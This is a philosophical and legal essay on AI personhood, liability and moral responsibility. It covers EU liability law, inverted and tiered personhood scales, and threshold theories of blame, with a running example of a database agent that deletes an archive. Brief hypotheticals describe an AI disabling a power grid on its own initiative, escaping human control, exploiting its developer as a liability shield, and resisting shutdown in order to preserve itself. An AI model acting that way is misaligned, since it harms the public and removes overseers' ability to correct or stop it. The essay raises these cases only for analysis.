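Many AI experts objected more broadly in an open letter to the Commission, saying that legal personhood for robots was inappropriate under any legal model. By 2020, Parliament saw no need for it either. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, reports that the main reason was practical, since anyone who is liable in civil law must have assets to pay with. A customer who won a judgment against an electronic person without money couldn't enforce it.

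### Degrees of legal standing

Mocanu is less satisfied with this retreat. She argues that when many firms contribute to a system and the chain of causes breaks between them, victims may have no effective way to get compensation. She also criticises the law's division of the world into persons and things. Western law once excluded women and slaves from full personhood, while some legal systems have granted personhood to rivers, idols and ships. Several European countries now deny that animals are things, but still treat them much like goods because the law has no other category for them.

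Her alternative starts from the "bundle theory", on which legal personhood is a collection of elements that an entity can hold in different combinations. She connects this with *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, a concept from German civil law that lets an entity be a legal person for some purposes but not others. From these she develops what she calls a gradient theory. A database agent with partial capacity might, for example, hold an insurance policy and be sued for up to the policy's value, without being able to own a house.

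Under partial capacity, the law can grant an AI system one element of personhood without the rest, which addresses the worry about farm robots demanding leave. But partial capacity alone doesn't show that an agent's standing should rise with its self-awareness or autonomy. Mocanu agrees with the legal theorists Chopra and White that AI personhood is decided rather than discovered. If they are right, more accurate measurements of a system could never settle its legal status.

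*Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, ties standing much more closely to measurement. It describes Mocanu's gradient as based on a system's function in society and proposes using the system's inner attributes instead. The word "enslaving" in the title refers to keeping conscious AI systems as property, with welfare protections, until society is ready to accept them as participants. The paper predicts that human chauvinism and fear of losing control will make equal rights politically impossible at first.

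The proposal assigns each system a score from 0 to 1 for self-awareness, consciousness and agency. Each score determines something different:

- rights = *f*<sub>R</sub>(self-awareness)
- protections = *f*<sub>P</sub>(consciousness)
- liabilities = *f*<sub>L</sub>(agency)

All three functions rise with the score. In a toy example for rights, a system with a self-awareness score below about a third gets freedom from coercion. A score in the middle third adds a requirement of consent, and a higher score brings full civil rights. This is a rising scale expressed in symbols, but only agency determines liability, while self-awareness determines what others owe the system.

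The author then groups systems into five tiers. Tier 1 consists of tools and Tier 2 of agents that can act within limits. Tier 3 systems can suffer and would have protections similar to those in animal welfare law. Tier 4 systems would remain property, with more oversight and liability. Tier 5 systems would have limited civil rights, though they could not vote or reproduce. Unlike Ashrafian, who modelled his tiers on Roman law, the author gives a rule for placing a system:

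Tier = min(consciousness tier, self-awareness tier, agency tier)

A system's lowest score determines its tier, so a system that reaches the third tier for self-awareness but only the second for consciousness and agency belongs in Tier 2.

Under this rule, a system that could suffer badly but do very little would have a low tier because of its low agency, and would lose protections that its capacity to suffer seems to call for. The proposal guards against this only where one underlying consciousness supports several "selves", in which case the system must have at least the protections that its consciousness score earns. There seems to be no good reason to limit that safeguard to systems with more than one self.

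The rule also fits today's machines poorly. The author places nearly all current language models in Tier 2, along with robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars, but scores their consciousness at zero, which would put them in Tier 1 under the minimum rule. The author resolves this by basing liability on agency alone and assigning it to the owner, so the owner of a more autonomous Tier 2 system bears more liability. On this scale, giving the database agent more autonomy would increase the company's liability, much as Parliament's resolution increases the trainer's.

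### What US courts have looked for

Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, has examined whether courts use the criteria that such scales rely on. Legal scholars who discuss personhood for AI systems tend to mention autonomy, intelligence and awareness. Banteka searched US case law from 1809 onwards for decisions about what makes an artificial entity, such as a corporation, a legal person. She ended up with 53 cases, ten from the Supreme Court, and found 32 different conditions for personhood in the judges' reasoning.

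Judges most often asked whether a statute made the entity a legal person (47 per cent of cases). They also considered whether the entity could sue and be sued (40 per cent) and whether a statute implicitly covered it (15 per cent). Autonomy was a condition in 2 per cent, or about one case, and intelligence and awareness were not among the conditions.

She also found that some courts reasoned circularly. They treated an entity as a legal person because it could sue, make contracts or own property, but legal personhood is normally what confers these abilities. This test would be useless for the database agent, which cannot sue because no law says it can. In a quarter of the cases from lower state courts, judges asked whether the entity was made up of individuals, a condition that a corporation may meet but software does not.

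Banteka concludes that existing law does not support personhood for AI systems and that legislators should hesitate before creating it. Her survey shows that scholars have little precedent for basing legal standing on awareness or autonomy. It is weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so, because nobody needed to ask whether a railway company was conscious, and the question was therefore unlikely to come up in these cases. Banteka describes her method as looking backwards at doctrine, and she does not address which consequences of personhood would be desirable.

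She does think consciousness matters elsewhere in the law. Someone who is asleep or in a coma remains a legal person, but their condition may make them less culpable for something they did, or not liable for it. So even for humans, awareness affects responsibility for particular acts more than it affects legal status. A rule that gives an AI system more legal standing as it becomes more self-aware conflates responsibility with status.

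### The inverted scale

*Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that misspells Banteka's name in its title, quotes and discusses her textbook chapter "AI Personhood on a Sliding Scale". Banteka agrees that legal personhood should be a bundle of rights and responsibilities rather than all or nothing. But she rejects what she describes as the prevailing spectrum, on which an AI entity gains more or better legal rights and duties as its autonomy, awareness or intentionality increases.

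Intentionality here means aiming at an outcome, as well as being aware that it will happen. Banteka borrows an example from the judge Richard Posner, in which railway managers know that their trains will kill some people at crossings every year but do not aim to cause those deaths. An AI system could likewise represent that a deletion will harm a customer without having the harm as its goal. On the prevailing spectrum, an increase in any of these qualities can be a reason for more legal standing.

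Her objection is that giving the machine more standing may reduce the liability of the people behind it. Incorporation can protect a company's decision-makers from personal liability for what the company does. Making an autonomous AI system a legal person could likewise protect its developer, its users and the corporation that deployed it. The protection would be greatest for the people behind the most autonomous systems, which developers may be least able to control.

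The post also considers how this would affect developers' incentives. Suppose a current model gives a user instructions for disabling the local power grid, and the user follows them. Under the rising scale, the model is not autonomous enough to count as a person, so its developer is liable. If a later model disables the grid on its own initiative, it is autonomous enough to count as a person, and its developer is protected. A developer that wanted to limit its costs would have a reason to avoid releasing the first kind of model but little financial reason to test the second.

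Banteka would reverse the scale, so that the more autonomous, aware or intentional an AI entity is, the narrower its bundle of rights and obligations. The developer of the model that attacked the grid by itself would then be liable and have a reason to test it thoroughly before release. According to the post, the developer of the less autonomous model would escape liability for its advice, which should encourage innovation with such systems.

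The argument works only if the machine's liability replaces its developer's. A legislature could avoid the problem by making both liable, as many legal systems do with employees and their employers. A rising scale of personhood would then not protect anyone else. But Banteka's warning still applies to proposals that offer such protection. One on Parliament's list would have let manufacturers, programmers, owners and users limit their liability if they contributed to a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance.

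Taken literally, her own rule gives the broadest legal standing to the least capable systems, and it is hard to see why a spreadsheet should have more of it than a self-directed agent. It may be safer to let a simple system make contracts, for example, because people can predict and supervise what it will do. That is a reason to allow it some legal powers, but it does not explain why the system needs to be a legal person. An ordinary rule that treats simple software as a tool would serve the same purpose.

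The post raises further difficulties about systems that escape human control. If nobody can shut a system down, its developer might have to pay for its actions indefinitely. A system that understood this could take risks knowing that the developer would pay, which would make the developer its liability shield. The developer may also be bankrupt, dead, unknown, or itself an AI system. Under the inverted scale, people should pay, but in these cases there may be nobody to sue.

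The most serious objection in the post concerns AI systems that matter morally. A system capable of joy and suffering might also be highly aware and autonomous. If any machine deserved legal protection for its own sake, this one would, but the inverted scale would give it the least. The law could forever prevent it from gaining freedom, receiving equal protection, or asserting a right not to be deleted. The post compares this to earlier denials of personhood to human beings. It also warns that a highly capable system that can only be property or be deleted has little reason to cooperate with the legal system.

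One reply is to separate liability for an AI system from the protections it receives. The law could hold a developer fully liable for a highly aware system and also prohibit the developer from making it suffer. Parents are liable for some of the damage their young children do, yet the children still have rights. *Ethically Enslaving AI* similarly ties protections to consciousness and liability to agency. The post also suggests that a better framework might treat constitutional rights and liability as separate questions.

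This reply works well for protection from cruelty but less well for freedom. If a developer has to pay for everything a system does, it will want the power to restrict, retrain or switch off the system. A right not to be deleted would remove one of those powers. The law could limit the developer's liability in return, but that would give developers back some of the protection that Banteka wanted to remove. So an inverted scale of liability can coexist with some rights for machines, though it becomes harder to justify as those rights expand.

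A scale can also determine how closely people must supervise a system without changing its legal status. The Responsibility Index, a regulatory proposal, is based on complexity, autonomy and predictability, with stricter oversight for systems that have high autonomy and low predictability. It leaves out self-awareness, which makes sense if the purpose is to prevent harm, because an unpredictable agent with access to an archive is dangerous whether or not it has a model of itself. Despite its name, such an index sets duties for people and gives no reason to blame a machine.

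### The law in October 2026

EU liability law has adopted neither electronic persons nor an inverted scale of personhood. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation in claims involving AI systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. National rules on negligence and contract therefore still govern many such claims.

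The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effects of any ability to keep learning after release. In 2017, the European Parliament had complained that the older directive required victims to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under the new one, a court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

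This helps only some victims of the database agent. The directive compensates individuals and covers destroyed data only if they were not used for professional purposes. A customer who stored family photographs in the archive might have a claim against the agent's developer. The company that lost its business records would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on other parts of national law. The agent's degree of autonomy would not reduce what the developer owed, and the agent itself would owe nothing.

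### Who pays for the archive

Suppose customers lose property worth €200,000 when the agent deletes the archive. One version of the agent asks the manager to approve each deletion, and the other deletes files on its own. Suppose also that a rising scale would make the second version an electronic person with a fund of €50,000, and that claims for property damage could not exceed the fund. Delvaux's first draft listed such a limit among the options for the Commission to explore.

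| Rule | The agent asks first | The agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delvaux's draft of 2016 | The people behind the agent pay most or all of the €200,000 | Their share falls, though long training increases the trainer's |
| Parliament's resolution of 2017 | People pay, and the trainer's share is smaller | People pay, and the trainer's share is larger |
| Rising scale with a liability shield | The company or developer pays €200,000 | The fund pays €50,000 and the customers lose €150,000 |
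| Banteka's inverted scale | The developer may have some protection | The company or developer pays €200,000 |

The third rule gives the company a financial reason, unrelated to the agent's work, to make the agent more autonomous. Removing the approval step could save the company and the developer €200,000 after an accident, less whatever they had paid into the fund. The customers would lose €150,000, although they had no say in whether the agent needed approval. A larger fund or compulsory insurance could protect them, but then the size of the fund would matter more than whether the agent was a person.

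The inverted scale removes this incentive, but it works badly for the cautious agent. If the manager approved the deletion, she and the company are the obvious parties to hold liable, and the agent's low autonomy is no reason to give it legal standing. The developer might deserve protection because the manager made the decision, but an ordinary rule about causation or fault could provide that protection.

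The inverted scale also does not guarantee that anyone will pay. If the company and the developer are both insolvent, making them liable for €200,000 gives the customers no more than making the agent liable. Parliament's proposals for compulsory insurance and a backup fund address that problem, and they would work without anyone measuring the agent's autonomy or self-awareness.

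## The case for a threshold instead of a scale

A law can make a machine liable, but it cannot make the machine an appropriate target of blame. On the threshold view, whether blame is appropriate depends on whether the machine has certain capacities. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) argues that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either.

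Some philosophers think a machine that is not a full moral agent can still be partially responsible for what people do, because it influences their behaviour. Others treat a person and a machine working together as a single hybrid agent, which might be a moral agent even if the machine alone is not. The machine would then bear some responsibility for its part in what the hybrid did. On that view, the manager and the database agent deleted the archive together, and the database agent is partly to blame.

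But influence alone is only causal responsibility. A misleading road sign influences drivers, but nobody thinks it deserves part of the blame for a crash. Belonging to a group doesn't do much to make an AI system responsible either, since a group can have capacities that some of its parts lack. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, gives the example of a future Boeing made up of people and AI agents. The people could still give the company moral understanding, but the company would be culpable for an action only if it could apply that understanding to it, which requires people to play an appropriate role in the action. If the AI agents did everything themselves, the company might not be culpable at all.

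A person's responsibility can also fall without the machine gaining any. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that an AI tool which extends someone's thinking can undermine her autonomy and make her less responsible. On the threshold view, the responsibility she loses does not pass to the tool.

The conditional claim leaves open whether robots can be moral agents. Strasser, who thinks moral agency comes in degrees, could accept the claim and add that a machine with minimal moral agency has minimal responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need a separate argument that robots are not moral agents.

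### Values that a machine cannot give up

Philosophers who deny that robots are moral agents usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion. Engineers can reply that they will build it into the next generation. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) avoid this exchange by supposing that the engineers have succeeded. Their imaginary robot is conscious, has emotions, knows the consequences of its actions and can reflect critically on its values. They argue that it might still not be a moral agent, because of how it acquired these capacities.

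The philosopher Alfred Mele tells a story about two equally talented colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to erase her competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and endorses her new values when she reflects on them. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

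Beth had earlier values for the brainwashers to remove, whereas a new robot has none. Mele covers this case by imagining a devil who creates an agent with values it cannot give up. He counts those values as compelled too, even though the devil overrode no earlier values.

Together, Hakli and Mäkelä's two papers give roughly this argument:

1. Only a moral agent can bear moral responsibility, and a partial share is still moral responsibility.
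2. A moral agent must be autonomous, at least to some extent, which means acting on values that are authentically its own.
3. A value is not authentically an agent's own if the agent has it through compulsion that it did not arrange, and so cannot shed it.
4. A robot needs some objective in order to do anything, and its designers install one that it cannot shed.
5. That objective guides everything the robot later learns and does.
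6. Robots therefore lack the autonomy that moral agency requires, and they bear no share of moral responsibility, either alone or as part of a group with people.

The fourth and fifth steps are meant to cover machines that learn. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to increase its score on a reward function. Suppose the developer rewarded the database agent for tidy records and it learned that old archives are usually clutter. Nobody programmed that belief, but it came from an objective that the developer chose and the agent could not reject.

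One objection is that genes and upbringing determine people's values too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of determination matters, not determination itself. They describe a man who adopts the values of his father, a tyrannical soldier, and kills for a living. After a couple of years he grows uneasy, has a crisis, gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could give up its values in this way.

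This reply works for the values the son learned from his father, but less well for the basic drives that helped him reject them. He did not choose to be troubled by bloodshed, and he probably couldn't stop minding pain. If every drive that people cannot shed undermined their autonomy, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that human drives are different because nobody designed them, but they follow Mele in holding that compulsion need not come from an agent, so evolution might also compel values. They need another reason why a reward function undermines autonomy and innate human drives do not. They set out to find support for the common intuition that robots are not responsible, and do not claim to have settled whether it is true.

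It is also unclear what kind of history responsibility requires. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, discusses imaginary agents who come into existence fully developed and have not yet acted. If responsibility requires the right kind of past, no machine could be responsible for its first action, but if it requires only the absence of the wrong kind, a machine whose values nobody had imposed could be responsible from the start.

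### Design as covert manipulation

*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing machines with companies. Companies can weigh options, represent goals and follow policies that define what counts as harm, and people hold them responsible without supposing that they are conscious. Machines can apparently do these things too, but Courtenage thinks they fail the control condition.

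His argument separates limiting what someone can do from controlling what she wants. Suppose a man secretly arranges things so that a woman can harm only one of two people. She may still be responsible if she genuinely wants to harm the one she picks. But she is not responsible if he implants the beliefs and desires that lead her to do it. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this kind of implanting "covert nonconstraining control", since nothing stops the victim from doing what she wants, but someone else has decided what she wants.

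Courtenage thinks design does the same to a machine, because a design is meant to assure the designers that the machine will pursue their goal. Adding randomness does not free the machine, since the designers also decided that it should follow the random result. Letting it rewrite its own code does not free it either, because it would judge each change by standards from the original design.

The point about rewriting code proves less than it seems to, because people also judge their values by other values they already hold, as the soldier's son did. Courtenage needs to show that human judgement has some source outside the influences that formed it, but he assumes this more than he argues for it.

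Companies also have designs, in the form of charters and policies, but Courtenage exempts them from the argument because they consist of people, whereas a machine only has people as its users and administrators. He holds that manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and a company's members have wills that the company's design did not determine. For example, a board whose members care about rivers might adopt an environmental policy that the founders never considered.

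He then concedes that a weak design might leave a robot enough freedom to be responsible. Engineers might give the robot only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and let it learn how from happy people. Courtenage does not say how weak the design would have to be, or that very capable AI systems would qualify.

The strength of a language model's design is hard to judge. Predicting the next piece of text is a very general objective, but developers usually then train the model to be helpful, refuse certain requests and behave in a consistent character. On Courtenage's view, this further training would seem to strengthen the model's excuse, so the more carefully a developer shaped its values, the less anyone could blame it. We do not usually reason this way about people, since a careful upbringing does not excuse an adult who steals.

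In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List observes that parents help to make their children who they are, yet an adult child is a separate agent whose conduct is not normally the parents' responsibility. He argues that AI systems above a certain level of autonomy are likewise new agents, however they came into existence. The comparison shows that an agent can owe its existence and much of its character to others and still be distinct from them, but it doesn't show that a machine's values are its own, because parents cannot set a child's goals as directly as an engineer can write a reward function.

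Hakli and Mäkelä would probably reject Courtenage's concession, since even a robot with a very general goal might be unable to give it up. To pass their test, a database agent would have to be able to decide to stop caring about keeping records in order. Few companies would knowingly release such an agent, so developers have a practical reason to keep their machines below this threshold.

### Whether a language model commits itself to anything

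Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, bases his argument in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) on how current language models work. He argues that only an agent capable of commitment can be morally responsible. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend commits herself to a course of action that she can later defend or repudiate, unlike someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure.

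Keshet thinks that commitment requires an agent to be able to take its actions as its own and to have mental states that mean something to the agent itself. He illustrates the second condition with a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because the thought means something to her.

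Keshet puts language models in the same category as the thermometer. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and a sampling procedure picks one. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, but Keshet says this randomness is not a choice. He takes the same view of models that write out intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers, since they still produce tokens from learned patterns and select answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score. He also notes that a model may generate a statement that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

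His account of training covers only models that learn by predicting the next token of existing text. Many developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a score determines how its parameters change. This makes it less accurate to say that a model only imitates text, but it does not help the model pass Hakli and Mäkelä's test, because somebody still chose how to score the answers.

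A more basic problem is that Keshet's central description might also fit a brain. Signals from the senses and the brain's current state go in, electrical and chemical processes transform them, and muscle movements come out. Some of these processes are noisy, and no single neuron understands anything. If being an input-output mapping ruled out commitment, people would be incapable of commitment too.

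List (2025) explains in *Can AI systems have free will?* why such a description does not settle the matter. A computer is a physical system with electricity flowing through it, but it also runs software, and engineers have to describe it at that level too. A person is likewise a collection of cells, yet we explain why she raised her arm in a meeting by saying that she intended to vote yes. Both descriptions can be true, so the question is whether describing a system as an agent with beliefs and goals explains its behaviour better than a lower-level description alone.

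List does not think every such description succeeds. Someone could say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants to warm it, but a mechanical explanation is simpler and works just as well. He says the same of a chess computer that scores each legal move and plays the best one.

Engineers could run this test on the database agent experimentally. Suppose they find an internal state that seems to represent the archive as a duplicate. If they switch that state off, the agent leaves the archive alone. If they switch it on and word the task differently, the agent deletes the archive again. These results would support saying that the agent deleted the archive because it believed the archive was a duplicate. If small changes in wording affected the agent's behaviour more than any such state did, the belief explanation would be much weaker.

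This gives Keshet's example about promises more weight than his description of the mechanism. Frequent contradictions are evidence that a model has no stable commitments, though some models can contradict themselves more often than others. Keshet would answer that even a perfectly consistent system might have states that mean nothing to it. But he also allows that meaningful states may have a purely physical basis, so he has to say what the brain has that the machine lacks. He suggests contact with the world, which models trained only on text do not have. He also cites studies suggesting that models which process images or sound as well often rely too heavily on text. This difference is plausible, but unlike the input-output description, engineers could reduce it.

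### Free will without moral responsibility

List thinks a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative courses of action, and controls what it does through its beliefs and goals. He agrees with Keshet that free will is not randomness. A fully deterministic program could still have alternatives when we describe it as an agent, because its beliefs and goals do not specify its full internal state and may be compatible with more than one action.

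He also rejects the idea that free will requires control over everything that formed one's character. Nobody could have such control, and judges don't require it before holding someone to a contract. This counts against any version of the argument from history on which machines are unfree merely because they did not choose their starting point. Hakli and Mäkelä's version is narrower, since it concerns only values that an agent cannot shed.

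But List treats free will as necessary, not sufficient, for moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, yet they largely lack the capacity for moral thinking. In his work on group agency, he argues that a responsible agent needs knowledge, control, and the ability to make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them. So List also accepts a threshold, but unlike Hakli and Mäkelä, he thinks machines could cross it.

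List's main evidence is that companies can already make moral judgements. A company with an ethics committee and a compliance department can judge a plan to be wrong and abandon it. One can object, as with Courtenage's argument, that the company's moral understanding comes from its human members. List replies that different kinds of agent might make moral judgements through different mechanisms, so a machine would need another way to do it. That makes responsible machines conceivable, but the example of companies is not evidence that engineers can build one. In 2021, List did not think any existing system qualified.

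He also warns against treating a responsibility gap as evidence that a machine is responsible. When a hurricane destroys a town and no person is to blame, it doesn't follow that the hurricane is. The same objection applies to Strasser's suggestion that machines might help to fill the gap.

### Blame without punishment

Another argument for excluding machines starts from the purpose of blame. Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, argued that nobody can hold a machine responsible because nobody can punish it. Hakli and Mäkelä explain his view as follows: holding someone responsible requires that reward and punishment be at least conceptually possible, and robots cannot suffer. A machine without assets also cannot compensate anyone.

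Like Tigard, Courtenage points out that people punish companies. But a company has assets, and its owners and managers mind losing them. Courtenage explains how a company can be free by referring to its members, and they may also be the reason it makes sense to fine it.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing future robots, which it assumes will be able to form and revise their own beliefs, desires and values and to learn from experience. A penalty might change how such a robot behaves, but retraining would too, so a defender of punishment has to explain what the penalty adds.

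A better reply to Sparrow is that someone can be answerable, in Tigard's sense, without being punishable. People blame the dead, and they blame friends they would never punish. They often want a living wrongdoer to explain what happened and make some attempt to put things right. List borrows Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for agents whose actions others can challenge with moral reasons, and who can give reasons in return. Suppose the database agent explains its mistake, accepts that it should have asked, restores most of the files from a backup and asks before every later deletion. It has then answered for what it did and repaired some of the damage without being punished.

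Keshet would say that the agent has only produced the words of an apology. That objection is fair if the agent defends the deletion in its next conversation or deletes another archive a week later. If it kept acting on its answer, that would be better evidence of commitment. So the fact that a machine can't be punished is a weak reason to exempt it from blame. There would be a much stronger reason if it couldn't stand by its own answers.

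### Degrees above the threshold

People above a threshold for responsibility can still deserve different amounts of blame. P. F. Strawson distinguished between excusing people and exempting them. A clerk who deletes an archive because a colleague mislabelled it has an excuse, though perhaps only a partial one if she could easily have checked. A toddler who hits the delete key is below the threshold and therefore exempt, because nobody expects a toddler to answer for such things.

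In terms of R = f(S, A), the simplest rule of this kind is a step followed by a slope. Let S and A run from 0 to 1, let A stand for moral autonomy, and suppose that an agent needs at least 0.5 on both:

f(S, A) = 0 if S < 0.5 or A < 0.5

f(S, A) = 0.2 + 0.8 × (S + A − 1) otherwise

An agent that barely reaches both thresholds has a responsibility of 0.2, and one with full scores has a responsibility of 1. The numbers are invented to illustrate how the rule differs from taking an average.

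| Agent | S | A | Average | Step then slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little self-awareness, high autonomy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same agent with more autonomy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Just below the self-awareness threshold | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.745 | 0 |
| At the self-awareness threshold | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| High on both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.84 |

More autonomy makes no difference below the threshold, even if it raises the average, while above it responsibility rises as it would on an ordinary scale. The jump from 0 to 0.6 is hard to defend because it depends on a difference of 0.01 in self-awareness. If the second line were 4 × (S − 0.5) × (A − 0.5), responsibility would rise gradually from zero, and an agent with scores of 0.51 and 1.0 would have a responsibility of 0.02.

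The argument from history causes more trouble for the formula. After the brainwashing, Ann and Beth have the same capacities, so if S and A measure only present capacities, any function of them gives both women the same value. Mele's view requires another factor:

R = H × f(S, A)

H is 0 if an agent's actions stem from compelled values and 1 if they do not. Under Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, every robot would have an H of 0, so even a robot with full scores for self-awareness and autonomy would have no moral responsibility. Courtenage would allow an H of 1 for a machine with a sufficiently weak design. One could instead include an agent's history in the definition of A, but then one could not measure a machine's autonomy just by observing what it can do now.

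## What kind of self-awareness responsibility requires

A rule that requires a certain level of self-awareness, such as the 0.5 in the step-then-slope formula, means little unless we specify what the agent must be aware of. For example, a clerk who deletes an archive may think she is emptying the recycle bin, and so not know what she is doing. She may see on a screen that "user 14" is deleting an archive but not realise that she is user 14. She may know that she is acting out of spite towards a colleague but be unable to question the spite. Or she may delete the archive knowingly but remember nothing the next day, so she cannot explain herself.

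Self-awareness could matter to responsibility because an agent has to know what it is doing, recognise the act as its own, revise its motives, or answer for the act afterwards. A machine might be able to do some of these things but not others. Philosophers who make self-awareness a condition of responsibility usually have only one or two of these abilities in mind, and they disagree about whether any of the four requires subjective experience.

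### Recognising an action as one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller arrive at self-awareness by elimination. They go through the usual conditions for responsibility, ask which of them a machine could never meet, and find only one serious candidate:

1. A responsible agent has to control its action and know certain things about it.
2. Control means responsiveness to reasons, which a machine could have. People have no special sense for detecting that someone needs help. They see waving arms and hear shouts, and a machine can detect those too.
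3. Knowledge requires beliefs, or states that do the same work. A system believes something if it draws inferences from it, is disposed to report it sincerely and lets it guide action. A machine could do all this.
4. The information has to be available for reasoning and action, but the agent need not have any experience of it.
5. Machines can represent an action's consequences and the alternatives to it. They can also represent whether it is permissible, using a function that takes an action and its circumstances and returns a verdict. Feedback can adjust this function.
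6. The agent also needs agential self-awareness, which requires a first-person or *de se* representation of what it is doing.
7. A name, description or label that picks out the agent is not enough for that.
8. Whether machines can be responsible therefore depends on what first-person representation requires, and nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of it.

The sixth and seventh steps rest on a story about Marta, who takes a substance that changes the colour of people's noses if they have COVID-19. Her nose changes colour, but a trick of the light hides this from her, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. Marta believes the neighbour but does not realise that she is that Marta. She now has a true belief about her own action and knows that such an action is wrong. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller still do not consider her responsible, because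 she does not think "I am going to the cinema with COVID-19".

Learning more facts would not necessarily help a system work out which one it is. In a thought experiment adapted from David Lewis, the robots C3PO and R2D2 know everything about their surroundings, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping, but neither can deduce from these facts which robot it is.

The fifth step needs more support, because a function can return "impermissible" even if the system has no idea why the action is wrong. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that if understanding morality is like understanding a language, then a system that can hold an intelligible conversation, as they thought GPT-3 already could, might also be able to hold a moral one. But a system can talk sensibly about promises without standing by anything it says, which was Keshet's complaint about language models.

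Some philosophers think that first-person representation depends on consciousness. They argue that a person who suddenly had C3PO's complete knowledge would know at once who she was, because she could draw on her own experience. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that this example does not prove experience is necessary, and that appealing to consciousness explains something mysterious by something even more mysterious. Sebastián proposes instead that basic first-person representations get their content from their role in self-maintenance, the process by which living things promote the conditions for their own survival. He and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not maintain itself, though they do not try to show that one could.

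Under this alternative, a database agent that worked to preserve itself might come closer to recognising its actions as its own. But it might also resist an administrator who tried to switch it off, and most developers care more about being able to switch an agent off than about being able to blame it.

A few philosophers, including Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept that, if these philosophers are right, people's reluctance to treat machines as moral agents is probably unjustified.

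### Whether there has to be a self

According to Farina, we must say what a self is before we can say whether a machine could represent itself. Some philosophers identify the self with a whole person, understood, for example, as a changing network of physical, psychological and social traits. Farina adopts a less demanding notion, the "minimal self", which is the sense that one's experiences are one's own. For example, someone with a sore foot feels the pain as their own without having to work out whose it is.

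Since people usually have this sense of ownership towards a living body, Farina suggests machines might acquire it by having living bodies too. One of her examples is a swimming robotic ray, reported by Harvard scientists in 2016, that combined rat heart tissue with a gold skeleton and followed a light. The other is "xenobots", which another team made from frog skin cells in 2021. They swim, respond to light, work together in swarms and eventually break apart.

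Neither example shows much, since an automatic street lamp also responds to light. Farina leaves open whether these robots have a sense of ownership, and whether anyone could find out. She says that a minimal self does not require reflective consciousness, but that a sense of ownership requires an ability to sense. She therefore concludes that agential self-awareness in machines depends on whether they can be phenomenally conscious. A database agent on an ordinary server might then fail her condition no matter how carefully it tracked its actions.

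It is also doubtful that ownership of a body is what matters for responsibility. If a colleague pushes the clerk's hand onto the delete key, the clerk experiences the hand as hers but does not regard the deletion as something she did. An agent without a body might also distinguish the commands it chose from those that another program sent in its name. Farina argues only that a sense of ownership is necessary. She points out that some animals have one, and we do not automatically hold them responsible for what they do.

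### Responsibility without experience

Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, asks what a machine would need to be a moral agent. He starts from two widely accepted requirements, the capacity to choose freely and the capacity to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong includes using moral concepts, grasping basic principles, and seeing which facts make a principle relevant. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that both capacities presuppose consciousness. He also argues that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

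Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency does not require experience. She imagines philosophers and engineers building a robot that is the best moral agent they can make, but with no way to give it experience. Its mental states can still be access-conscious, meaning their contents are available to processes such as memory and reasoning. She then asks whether the robot would lack any of four capacities that moral agents need.

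To be responsible, a robot has to be able to act intentionally, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs and desires don't have to involve any feeling. Someone who takes her passport to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Someone can also want a marker for the whiteboard without any particular feeling of wanting.

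The robot also needs moral concepts, and pain is a hard case because much of the ordinary concept seems to come from feeling it. Semler answers that the robot could know how pain affects behaviour, that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing pain is bad. This is the concept people use when they think about someone else's pain.

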